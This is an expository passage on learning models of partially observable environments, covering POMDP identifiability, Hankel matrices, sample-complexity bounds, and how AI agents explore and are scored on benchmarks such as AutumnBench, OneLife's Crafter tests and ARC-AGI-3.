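An agent that knows all these probabilities can calculate its *belief*, the probability of each state given everything it has done and seen. Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and a sensor reports its position correctly 90% of the time. One "open" reading raises the probability that the valve is open to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%.

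An agent that is still learning the model can't do this calculation. It also can't count transitions, as the robot on the icy ramp did, because it doesn't know which state it was in. It can only estimate how likely each sequence of observations is after each sequence of actions, and as the box shows, this may not be enough.

The agent could at least prefer the box with one state because it is simpler. Preferring the smallest model always works for deterministic machines, because merging indistinguishable states leaves a single smallest model. But when outcomes are random, there can be several smallest models.

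### Sense, float and reset

Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, give an example with three states in a row, which can be called left, middle and right. The agent has three actions:

- *Sense* shows 1 if the state is left and 0 otherwise. It doesn't change the state.
- *Reset* shows the same as sense, then moves the system to the left state.
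- *Float* moves the system at random and always shows 0.

The agent's data fit two different sets of probabilities for float:

| From | To | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left / middle / right | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.526 / 0.074 |
| middle | left / middle / right | 0.5 / 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.475 / 0.126 / 0.399 |
| right | left / middle / right | 0 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.526 / 0.474 |

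A system in the second model's "middle" state behaves like one that has a 95% chance of being in the first model's middle state and a 5% chance of being in its right state. The left and right states mean the same in both models.

The second model's probabilities follow from this. In the first model, floating from the left state leads to the middle with probability 0.5 and to the right with probability 0.1. To match the first model's 0.5, the second model must assign its mixed state a probability of 0.5/0.95 = 0.526. The mixed state then contributes 0.05 × 0.526 = 0.026 to the probability of being on the right, which leaves 0.1 − 0.026 = 0.074 for the right state itself.

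Suppose the agent resets the system, floats one or more times and then senses. Both models give the same probability of seeing a 1:

| Number of floats | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.314 |

The two models also agree on every other sequence. This mixture is 95 to 5, but any share of the right state up to one sixth gives valid probabilities, so infinitely many three-state models fit the same data.

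The ambiguity arises because sense and reset give the same results in the middle and right states. In another version of the example, the agent receives a reward for acting in the middle state. If it can see this reward, it can tell all three states apart.

### The Hankel matrix

Shaw and colleagues prove that the models agree by using a *Hankel matrix*. This table has a row for every possible past and a column for every possible future, where each past or future is a sequence of actions and observations. Each entry is the probability of all the observations in that past and that future, given the actions. Dividing a row by the probability of its past gives the probabilities of futures given that past. Part of the table for the first model, after this division, looks like this:

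| Past | Any future | Sense shows 1 | Float, then sense shows 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reset | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| reset, float | 1 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| reset, float, float | 1 | 0.41 | 0.314 |

The table contains only actions and observations, so an agent with unlimited data could fill in as many entries as it liked. In a POMDP, each entry is a sum over hidden states. After a reset and one float, the first model's belief is 0.4 left, 0.5 middle and 0.1 right. The probability of seeing a 1 after another float and then a sense is 0.4 from the left, 0.5 from the middle and 0 from the right. The entry is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.41.

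The table is thus the product of two matrices, one containing the beliefs and the other containing the probabilities of futures from each state. With only two hidden states, every row would be a combination of two basic rows. None of the three rows above is a combination of the other two, so every model of this system needs at least three states.

But a matrix can be written as a product in many ways. For any invertible matrix P, multiplying the beliefs by P⁻¹ and the futures by P leaves the product unchanged. This change of basis turns each transition matrix T into PTP⁻¹. Most choices of P produce negative numbers or numbers above 1, which can't be probabilities. If P only reorders the states, the result is the same model with the states renamed. In the example, P contains the 95-to-5 mixture, and the result is a valid POMDP that differs from the first in more than the names of its states.

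### Recovering the model up to groups of states

Shaw and colleagues also describe a four-step method for recovering as much of the model as possible. They were thinking of robots that have to work out hidden mechanisms such as locks.

1. The agent takes random actions for a long time and estimates the Hankel matrix by counting how often each short sequence occurs.
2. It writes the matrix as a product of two smaller ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of independent rows equals the number of states. The result is a *predictive state representation*, which predicts observations correctly but is expressed in an unknown basis P.
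3. For each action a and observation o, this representation includes a matrix equal to P·O·T·P⁻¹, where T holds the transition probabilities for a, and O is a diagonal matrix with the probability of o in each state. Adding these matrices over all observations gives P·T·P⁻¹. If T is invertible, the agent can divide it out, leaving P·O·P⁻¹. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the observation probabilities, and its eigenvectors reveal P.
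4. If several states have the same observation probabilities for every invertible action, their eigenvalues are equal and the eigenvectors are not unique. The agent then treats these states as one group.

The agent learns the probability of being in each group after any sequence of actions and observations. In the example, the left state forms one group, and the middle and right states form the other. All the rival models give the same probability of being in the left state at any moment. If each state forms its own group, the agent recovers the whole POMDP.

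An action's transition matrix is invertible if the action doesn't erase information about where the system was. Reset erases all of it. Shaw and colleagues show that an action that succeeds with probability p and otherwise changes nothing has an invertible matrix, as long as p is not 1/2 or 1. The case p = 1/2 is an exception because a switch that flips half the time is equally likely to end up on or off, whichever way it started.

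Random exploration must also keep returning the agent to every state, and the method recovers the exact answer only in the limit of unlimited data. The Hankel matrix grows exponentially with the length of the sequences in it, so the method has worked only on small problems so far.

### The same limit in linear control systems

Control engineers have known of a similar limit since the 1960s. Suppose a system's state follows s(t+1) = A·s(t) + B·a(t), where a(t) is the input, and the engineer sees only the output o(t) = C·s(t). If the system starts at rest, its response to any input depends only on the products CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. Replacing A, B and C with PAP⁻¹, PB and CP⁻¹, for any invertible matrix P, leaves all these products the same, so the engineer cannot distinguish the two systems by their responses.

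If the state is a single number, one engineer might use A = 0.9, B = 2 and C = 3, and another A = 0.9, B = 6 and C = 1. Both models predict that an input of 1 will produce outputs of 6, 5.4, 4.86 and so on. The two models differ only in the units they use for the hidden state.

The products also leave out any part of the state that the input can't influence (the uncontrollable part) or that never affects the output (the unobservable part). The idle wheel in the door's lock is unobservable. Input and output data therefore determine only the part that is both controllable and observable, up to a change of basis.

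The ambiguity is greater than in a POMDP because the matrix entries don't have to be probabilities, so every invertible matrix P gives a valid model. This is rarely a problem for engineers, who usually want to control the output, because the equivalent models all predict the same output.

### Predicting correctly with the wrong states

Predictions about observations don't depend on the choice of basis either. A predictive state representation calculates the probability of a sequence by multiplying one matrix for each step, and after a change of basis every P⁻¹ cancels the P next to it. An agent can therefore predict the probability of any sequence of observations without knowing what the hidden states are.

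Shaw and colleagues compared their method with expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating the hidden states and adjusting the probabilities. Expectation-maximisation repeatedly converged to models that predicted observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities. In their tests on three small problems where the agent could observe its rewards, a planner earned about as much reward with the recovered POMDP as with the true model or a predictive state representation.

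Problems arise when the goal refers to a hidden state. Suppose the right state in the example stands for a tank that is about to overflow, and the agent must never let this happen. In the first model, a single float after a reset leads there with probability 0.1, but in the rival model with a one-sixth mixture, the probability is 0. The agent can't find out which model is true with its actions, so it can't tell whether floating once is safe.

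Even if the agent could identify the states, a goal stated in terms of observations might be a poor substitute for one stated in terms of states. Shaw and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to stay in the middle of a short hallway, where its sensors confused the two ends. They first rewarded the robot for the mixture of readings typical of the middle. But a robot that doesn't know where it is can expect the same mixture, so the planner rated staying in the middle and resetting to a random position equally, and the robot wasted moves on resets. When they instead rewarded the hidden state with the most ambiguous readings, the robot learned to stay in the middle once it had enough data to estimate the transitions.

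### When learning takes exponentially long

Learning to act well in a POMDP can also take an enormous number of trials, even if the agent has only one goal and doesn't need a full model. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 proof that the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode (the horizon).

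The proof uses a combination lock whose observations don't show whether the agent is making progress. If the agent can see the state, the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially, even when it has to prepare for every possible goal.

### Observations that reveal enough

A lock of this kind is an extreme case, because its observations are useless. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, exclude such cases by requiring the POMDP to be *weakly revealing*. They write the observation probabilities as a matrix O with a column for each state, and require that

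‖O·x‖ ≥ α·‖x‖

for every vector x and some constant α above 0, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. If x is the difference between two beliefs, O·x is the difference between the observations they predict. The condition therefore guarantees that different beliefs lead to noticeably different observations. A larger α makes the states easier to tell apart.

For the valve, a sensor that is right with probability p has α = 2p − 1. A sensor that is right 90% of the time has α = 0.8, one that is right 60% of the time has α = 0.2, and one that is right half the time has α = 0.

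A single observation can't satisfy this condition if there are more states than possible observations. Liu and colleagues therefore also allow the agent to use the next m observations, along with the m − 1 actions between them. These multi-step conditions cover systems in which the agent has to act before its observations can distinguish the states.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. From these, it picks the model with the highest predicted reward, follows the best policy for that model, and adds the results to the data. If the prediction was too high, the new data are evidence against the model. Liu and colleagues prove that this algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with a polynomial number of samples.

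Chen and colleagues give the best known bounds. The table shows the number of episodes that is enough to come within ε of the best possible reward, and the number that any algorithm needs in the worst case. S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations. The table omits constants, logarithms and powers of the horizon, and assumes that O is at least S × A.

| Observations needed | Enough | Necessary |
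|---|---|---|
| one | S²OA/(α²ε²) | S·√O·A/(α²ε²) |
| m (two or more) | S²OA^m/(α²ε²) | (S^1.5 + SA)·√O·A^(m−1)/(α²ε²) |

Both bounds grow as 1/α², so replacing the 90% sensor with the 60% sensor multiplies them by 16. If the agent needs several observations to distinguish the states, both bounds also grow exponentially with m. With ten actions, each additional step multiplies the number of episodes by ten. The upper and lower bounds still differ. In the one-observation case, with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 possible observations, the upper bound is about 70 times the lower bound.

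These figures count only samples. Liu and colleagues point out that their algorithm also takes too much computation to be practical. Even when the model is known, finding the best policy is intractable in general.

The weakly revealing condition doesn't guarantee that the agent can recover the hidden states, either. The sense-float-reset example meets a multi-step version of the condition, adapted to observations that depend on the action. Sensing right away distinguishes the left state from the other two, and floating before sensing distinguishes the middle from the right. The example still has infinitely many valid models. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who assume that rewards depend on observations, because all these models predict the same observations.

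### Observations that identify the state

In some environments, the agent can eventually work out the exact state from what it sees. Suppose a robot receives photographs from several rooms. It may never see the same photograph twice, but each one could have come from only one room. Researchers call this a *block MDP*. The robot has to learn which photographs come from the same room, and can then treat the rooms as visible states. Liu and colleagues show that block MDPs are weakly revealing, with α at least 1/√O.

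In a broader class of environments, called *m-step decodable*, the last few observations and actions determine the current state. For the two-knock door, the last two observations are enough. The weakly revealing condition instead concerns what future observations would reveal about the current state.

### Paying to see the state

An agent may also be able to measure the hidden state, but measuring has drawbacks. For example, a robot can switch on a sensor that uses a lot of power, or a health app can ask users how they feel. In earlier models of this problem, each measurement carried a fixed penalty that the agent could see. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers measurements that do harm later, such as surveys that gradually make users lose interest in the app.

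At each step, their agent first decides whether to measure and then chooses an ordinary action. They prove that if the numbers of states and steps are finite and the agent can see its rewards, the option to measure makes the environment weakly revealing with α = 1 and m = 2. The agent can therefore learn a nearly optimal policy from a polynomial number of samples. Measuring plays the same role as a keyhole between the two rooms with the switch and the lamp.

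Measurements remain useful even after the agent knows the model, because random events keep making the current state uncertain. Gao and colleagues split the value of a measurement into its immediate effect on the next decision and its delayed effect. The immediate effect can't be negative, since the agent could ignore the result, but the delayed effect can be negative enough to outweigh it.

The method was tested in simulations based on 42 participants in HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to exercise. The hidden state was each user's commitment to being active. When surveys did no harm, sending one every day worked best. When surveys did a little harm and the right time for a notification depended enough on the user's commitment, an agent that chose when to send a survey earned the most reward. If commitment hardly affected the best decision, it was better never to send one.

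Harmful measurements also make it harder to recover the full model. To record what an action does from a known state, the agent has to measure the state first, and the measurement may change the outcome. The agent then has to infer what would have happened without it.

### Treating recent history as the state

An agent can use its last m observations and the actions between them instead of looking for hidden states. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) analyse this approach in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*. Their agent acts at random, counts how often each window of recent history leads to each new one, and plans with the resulting table as if it were an ordinary Markov decision process. For the heads-or-tails box, it would learn that either side is equally likely to come next, without considering how many states the box has.

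The counts don't come from independent trials, because what happens next can also depend on events before the window. Jordan and Kamgarpour deal with this by assuming that the influence of old events fades quickly. Every action must lead from any state to any other with probability at least α, and every state must give any observation with probability at least β. (This α is unrelated to the one in the weakly revealing condition.) The effect of everything before the window is then at most (1 − ρ)^(m−1), where ρ = Sαβ.

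For a fixed window, the number of steps needed provably grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error in the estimated probabilities. Earlier results for similar methods gave 1/ε⁴. At an error of 0.1, this reduces the factor from 10,000 to 100. The same rate applies when states are visible, and no method can improve on it. But ε can't be smaller than 2(1 − ρ)^(m−1), where m is the window length, so high accuracy requires a long window, and the number of steps grows exponentially with m.

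The guarantee is very weak for the paper's example, a two-state system with α = 0.05 and β = 0.025. Here ρ is only 0.0025, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes a window of about 1,200 steps. No agent could collect enough data for that. But in simulations, windows of one to five steps worked well. With enough data, the agent's policy approached the best one for each window length, and longer windows allowed better policies. One of the actions was a probe that usually revealed the state. For short windows, the best policy was to probe once, rely on the result for m steps and then probe again.

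### When a better fit means a better model

Many learning methods look for the model with the highest likelihood, meaning the one that gives the recorded data the highest probability. A good fit doesn't guarantee the right model, since all the rival versions of sense-float-reset fit equally well. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, work out when a good fit does guarantee the right model.

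They first consider POMDPs with no more states than observations, and assume four things:

- A single observation is weakly revealing.
- Every action has an invertible transition matrix.
- The agent has at least some minimum probability of trying each action, whatever it has just observed.
- The agent keeps returning to every state, and the influence of its starting state fades.

Under these assumptions, a model that fits the data almost as well as the true one must have nearly the right probabilities, though its states may be labeled differently. After n steps, its error is at most a constant times √(H/n). Here H is the difference in log-likelihood between the two models, plus a term that grows with the number of unknown probabilities and the logarithm of n. With four times as much data, this bound is about half as large if the difference in fit stays small.

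The two-state version of the heads-or-tails box satisfies the first assumption, since each state always shows its own side. It fails the second, because the next state doesn't depend on the current one. (Zhang and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker condition on the transitions.)

If there are more states than observations, the agent needs action sequences that reveal the state over several steps. Any two states must also differ in the observations they give immediately. Zhang and colleagues show that recovery can be impossible when this second requirement isn't met. The middle and right states of sense-float-reset don't meet it.

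Even these conditions do not guarantee fast learning. Zhang and colleagues construct POMDPs that meet all of them but require a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of states. In these POMDPs, past observations contain almost no information about some differences between states. Also requiring the past to be informative enough reduces the number of observations needed to a polynomial.

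The theorem applies to any model that fits well enough, regardless of how it was found. It doesn't help find such a model, and a search method such as expectation-maximisation can get stuck on a poor fit. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that never restarts needs the full model to act nearly optimally.

Even a fully recovered model doesn't include names for its states. If an engineer has forbidden a machine's "overheated" state, someone has to work out which recovered state that is. Zhang and colleagues suggest matching states to known signatures, such as a sensor pattern that usually accompanies overheating.

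## AI agents exploring unfamiliar game worlds

A player who starts an unfamiliar video game without instructions faces several of the earlier problems at once. Part of the state may be hidden, outcomes may be random, some moves may be impossible to undo, and the player doesn't know which of these apply. General-purpose AI models now play such games. Winning is weak evidence that a player has learned a complete model of the game, because a player can win without knowing all the rules.

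*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents WorldTest, a method that separates exploration from testing. The agent first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no reward or goal, and can reset the world at any time. It then takes a test in a version of the world with something changed or a goal added. As in reward-free exploration, the agent must collect its data before it knows the exact task, although it knows which type of test to expect. Only its actions in the test count towards the score, so people and AI models can take the same tests.

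AutumnBench is a set of 43 worlds for this method. Each is a grid of coloured cells, from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25. The player can press four arrow keys, click on a cell, wait or reset. Outcomes are random in 17 of the worlds, and many worlds have hidden variables, such as a timer. Each world comes with three tests:

- **Masked frames.** The agent watches a recording in which part of the grid is covered towards the end, and picks the hidden part of the last frame from six options.
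- **Change detection.** The agent plays a version in which one rule changes partway through, and has to report when the change first showed.
- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given pattern, without resets.

Warrier and colleagues use a treasure hunt on a 5 × 5 grid to show how such worlds work. The player moves a grey probe, and a blue bar shows roughly how close it is to the nearest treasure. At every step, the program calculates the squared distance and randomly adds −1, 0 or 1. Waiting is therefore a useful experiment, because a probe that stands still near a treasure gets three different readings over time, and the middle one is correct. After ten readings, the player has about a 97% chance of having seen both the highest and the lowest.

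### A blue cell that moves by itself

Warrier and colleagues also published the notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept in a world with a single blue cell on a black grid. Claude pressed "right" and the cell moved left. After a few more presses, it concluded that "left" moves the cell right and the other three keys move it left. At the left edge, the same key did not always move the cell, which Claude attributed to the boundary.

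This world is one of the 17 random ones, and Warrier and colleagues list it among those that visibly change between actions. If the cell happens to move when the agent presses a key, the key can seem to have caused the move.

Claude could have checked by waiting for several steps, but its notes record no waiting before the test. The test recording began with several waits, during which the cell moved. Claude noted that this differed from what it had seen before. It described the movement first as an oscillation and later as a steady drift, but never considered that it might be random.

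### What the scores measure

People scored 90.2% on AutumnBench, and the best AI model in the comparison scored 39.9%. The table gives each model's average score as a percentage.

| Model | All tests | Change detection | Masked frames | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 27.5 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
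| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9 | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4 | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7 | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

Opus 4.6 was a later addition, to check whether newer models had caught up with people. Several stronger models have come out since.

The comparison favours people because each model had one attempt at each problem, while the human score is the 80th percentile of twenty participants' results. A problem therefore counts as solved by people if roughly the best fifth of them solved it. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because many online participants make little effort.

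The scores are also hard to read as measures of what a model has learned. Guessing gives 16.7% on masked frames. In the planning tests, an agent that pressed keys at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 39.9% of the time on average, more often than every model except Opus 4.6. In change detection, an answer that is twice as late as it should be still earns 0.71 points by the paper's formula, and an extremely late one earns about 0.2.

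Conversely, an agent with a perfect model can get a low score. Warrier and colleagues tested a program that could simulate every world using its true rules. It scored lower than people on all three kinds of test, partly because it had to search for plans and deal with random outcomes. A wrong answer can therefore come from a gap in the agent's model or from poor use of a correct one.

### How people and models experimented

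When exploring, people used about 12.5% of their actions to reset and about 12.5% to wait, by a count that ignores repeats. For every model, resets and waits together made up less than 7%. People reset every world at least once, while Claude Sonnet 4 never reset 31 of the 43 worlds.

People also tended to repeat their earlier actions after a reset. Warrier and colleagues measured how much of the action sequence just before each reset recurred in the same order just after it. The average was 64% for people and between 19% and 36% for the models. Repeating a sequence with one small change after a reset is a controlled experiment, because both runs start from the same state.

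Warrier and colleagues note that they have not shown that resets cause better learning. The difference in waiting between people and models may also come partly from the set-up. On people's screens, the world advanced three to eight times a second even if they did nothing, so they could hardly avoid seeing how it changed on its own, while the models had to choose to wait.

An AI agent can fail because it never triggered a rule or because it drew the wrong conclusion from its observations. Warrier and colleagues' data help separate these causes. Each world's program contains rules that take effect under certain conditions, and the researchers measured what share of these rules each player triggered while exploring. The average was 92.5% for people, 82.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, 78.4% for o3 and between 69% and 74% for the other three models in the original comparison.

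The models missed some rules, but Sonnet triggered more than four fifths of the rules and scored only 25.6%, so missed rules probably don't explain most of its failures. Within each model, the correlation between coverage and score across worlds ranged from 0.29 to 0.40, so coverage accounts for at most 16% of the variation in scores.

But triggering a rule once may not be enough to learn it, so these figures could understate how much poor exploration matters. A cleaner experiment would give a model the record of a person's exploration and measure how much the model's score improved. Jewett and colleagues did something similar when they trained other learners on the data OHCAM had collected.

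The models also had trouble revising the rules they had inferred. Warrier and colleagues report that the models often recognised that a test recording contradicted a rule, but still used that rule to make their predictions.

### Writing the rules of a random world as code

Test scores give only indirect evidence of the rules an agent has learned. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called OneLife that writes the rules it learns as a program, so people can read them directly.

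OneLife was tested on a version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies that move partly at random. It receives the complete state as structured text, so nothing is hidden. But a state can have more than 100 entries, so there are too many possible states to count outcomes separately for every state and action. OneLife also gets only one episode to explore, with no reward or goal.

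It works in three steps.

1. A language model plays the game and tries to discover as many rules as possible. A player that acts at random dies too soon to see much. The language model's instructions explain what survival games are generally like, for example that there may be enemies, but leave out the rules of this one.
2. For each recorded step, a program lists what changed and asks a language model to write a "law" that would explain each change. A law is a short piece of Python code with a precondition and an effect, much like a STRIPS action, except that the effect can be a set of probabilities. One law might cover the player's movement and another a zombie's.
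3. Many of these laws are wrong, so OneLife gives each one a weight and adjusts the weights to fit the recorded data.

When several laws predict the same part of the state, OneLife raises each law's probability to the power of that law's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose one law gives a zombie a 60% chance of approaching and a 40% chance of staying put, and another gives 20% and 80%. If both weights are 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the combined chance of approaching is 0.12/0.44, or 27%. If the second law's weight is 0 instead, that law has no effect and the chance is 60%.

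Khan and colleagues tested the learned models by having each one rank 7 to 11 candidate next states, only one of which was true. Each of the others broke a rule, for example by letting the player make a tool without the materials. The table shows how often each method ranked the true state first, and its mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score when first place scores 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on.

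| Method | True state first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% | 0.322 |
| WorldCoder, which assumes a deterministic world | 0% | 0.264 |
| OneLife's laws, weighted by the earlier PoE-World method | 10.8% | 0.351 |
| OneLife's laws without learned weights | 13.0% | 0.429 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 |

OneLife did better than the PoE-World method in 16 of 23 scenarios. But it ranked the true state first less than a fifth of the time, so it was far from recovering the game's transition system.

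All the methods learned from data collected by OneLife's exploration policy, so the table doesn't show how much a better policy would help. Exploration still limits what any of them can learn, because OneLife writes laws only for changes it has recorded. The scenarios covered everything a player can achieve, up to making an iron sword. If the exploring player died before finding iron, its data contained nothing about what iron is for.

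The model was still useful for planning. In each of three tests, Khan and colleagues used the learned model to simulate two plans, such as making a sword before fighting zombies or attacking them right away. The model ranked the better plan higher all three times. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), attributed the early gap between people and AI systems partly to the systems' poor exploration and failure to revise hypotheses.

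Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the 25 public games at its highest reasoning setting. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that the same model reached 85.1% when its harness (the software that connects a model to its task) let it write code to simulate the game and keep a lasting memory. The two tests had different budgets, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

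OpenAI also found large gains from much simpler changes. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. Some of the earlier failures were therefore due to forgetting, which can force an agent to start again even if it explored well and reasoned correctly.

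ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a different set-up, called a provider adapter, according to EconoTimes (October 2026). By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

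Entrants in the ARC Prize competition must run their systems offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Its agents test hypotheses with short series of actions. They save confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files, which they can consult after the original observations have dropped out of the model's context.

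A high score doesn't necessarily mean the agent understood the game. In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) reports that all 25 public games are "reachable" by strategies that need no intelligence, including ten by a single blind move and eight by repeating one action. Liew concludes that only the private games can test intelligent exploration. But random play scored zero in the same experiments, so these shortcuts are not an easy way to get a high score.

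ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns to solve each game, so even a perfect score on the private games would not show that an agent had recovered the full transition system. If a game contains a lever that no winning route requires, pulling it wastes a move, so the most efficient player never learns what it does. At best, the score shows that the agent has learned enough of the rules to win, which is similar to having what Mehta and colleagues call an "adequate" model.

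### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Success at enough different goals does imply an accurate model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can see the full state. In their proof, mentioned at the start, an investigator recovers a model from the agent's choices.

The icy ramp shows how. Suppose an investigator wants to know the probability that the robot succeeds when it climbs from the bottom, which is 0.1. The investigator gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

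- wait on the first move, and then succeed *at most k times* in 100 climbs from the bottom
- climb on the first move, and then succeed *more than k times* in 100 climbs from the bottom.

The robot has unlimited time and can always get back to the bottom, so its chance of meeting either condition depends only on k and the probability of success. Its first move reveals which option it has chosen. A perfect robot chooses as follows:

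| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.68 | more than k |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.55 | more than k |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.42 | at most k |
| 11 | 0.70 | 0.30 | at most k |

The robot switches at k = 10, so the investigator estimates the probability as 10/100 = 0.1. Repeating this for each of the 32 probabilities in the ramp's table recovers the whole transition system.

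The method also works if the robot makes mistakes. Richens and colleagues assume only that its chance of meeting each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If δ = 0.5, the robot can choose either option when k is 9 or 10, since the worse option is more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. It must still choose correctly at k = 8 and k = 11, so the switch comes at 9, 10 or 11, and the estimate is between 0.09 and 0.11.

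### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability and n is the depth of the goals, meaning the number of sub-goals in a row. Each climb counts as two sub-goals (attempting it and getting the right result) and the first move counts as one, so 100 climbs have a depth of 201. For P = 0.1, the bound is 0.03 for a perfect robot and 0.042 for one with δ = 0.5. The figure of 0.03 is also the standard deviation of the success rate in 100 real climbs, so the perfect robot's choices are about as informative as watching it climb 100 times.

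Longer goals can compensate for a high failure rate. A robot with δ = 0.9 needs ten times as many climbs as a perfect robot to get the same bound. If every outcome has probability 0 or 1, the bound is zero, because any robot with δ below 1 must choose correctly between an impossible option and a certain one.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully visible environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent has at least two actions and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

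The agent must also be able to pursue goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from an agent's choices if its goals concern only immediate outcomes. For example, if the goal is to be at position 1 after the next move, a robot at the bottom of the ramp should climb whether its chance of success is 0.1 or 0.9, so we can't infer the chance from its choice.

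Even a very capable agent may not know about rare transitions. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the bound for 100 tries is about 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent could meet the theorem's conditions without knowing that the outcome is possible. As with direct counting, any finite standard of competence allows such gaps.

Benchmark scores don't establish the competence that the theorem requires. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that an agent can reach the goals the benchmark's designers chose. To recover every transition by this method, the investigator needs the agent to do well on goals about every action in every state, including goals that no game would reward. The theorem also doesn't show how an agent could become this competent, so it doesn't guarantee that exploration will succeed.

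### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The investigator checks which first move the agent is more likely to make. This works only if the failure rate is below 1/2, because a robot that tosses a coin between the two options always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and the investigator learns nothing from its choices. The bound is also looser. For 100 climbs and δ = 0.2, it is 0.059, compared with 0.034 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

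The same paper shows that simpler goals can be enough for agents that don't randomise. The investigator offers a choice between a number of successes in a row and a number of failures in a row. On the ramp, a perfect robot prefers 21 failures in a row to one success, since 0.9^21 is about 0.109 and the chance of one success is 0.1. It prefers one success to 22 failures in a row, since 0.9^22 is about 0.098. These two choices alone show that the probability of success is between 0.099 and 0.103. In general, the error shrinks as log(n)/n instead of 1/√n.

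Surprisingly, the result extends to hidden states. Suppose fog covers the ramp, so the robot never knows its position, but the goals still refer to its true position. If the robot moves at random for long enough, it will have climbed from the bottom 100 times, without knowing when. The number of successes has the same distribution as in clear weather, so the chances in the table above don't change and the robot still has to make the right first move. An investigator can therefore recover all the transition probabilities between the true states, with the same error bound as for randomised agents. The proof does not recover the observation probabilities, and the robot may meet a goal without ever finding out.

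But the robot could not have learned these probabilities by exploring in the fog. If every position looks the same, its observations are identical whether climbing succeeds one time in ten or nine times in ten. To choose well, it would need outside help, such as a trainer who tells it when it has met a goal, and that would give it information about the hidden state. The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier examples of hidden states that no experiment can identify, because in those environments an agent can't reach the required level of competence through its own observations.

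The result depends on stating the goals in terms of true states. If the goals refer only to what the robot sees and everything looks the same, the best behaviour doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so an investigator can't learn them from the robot's choices. If observations distinguish some states but not others, it is still unknown which transitions an investigator could recover from an agent that is competent only at goals about its observations. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the proof, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.
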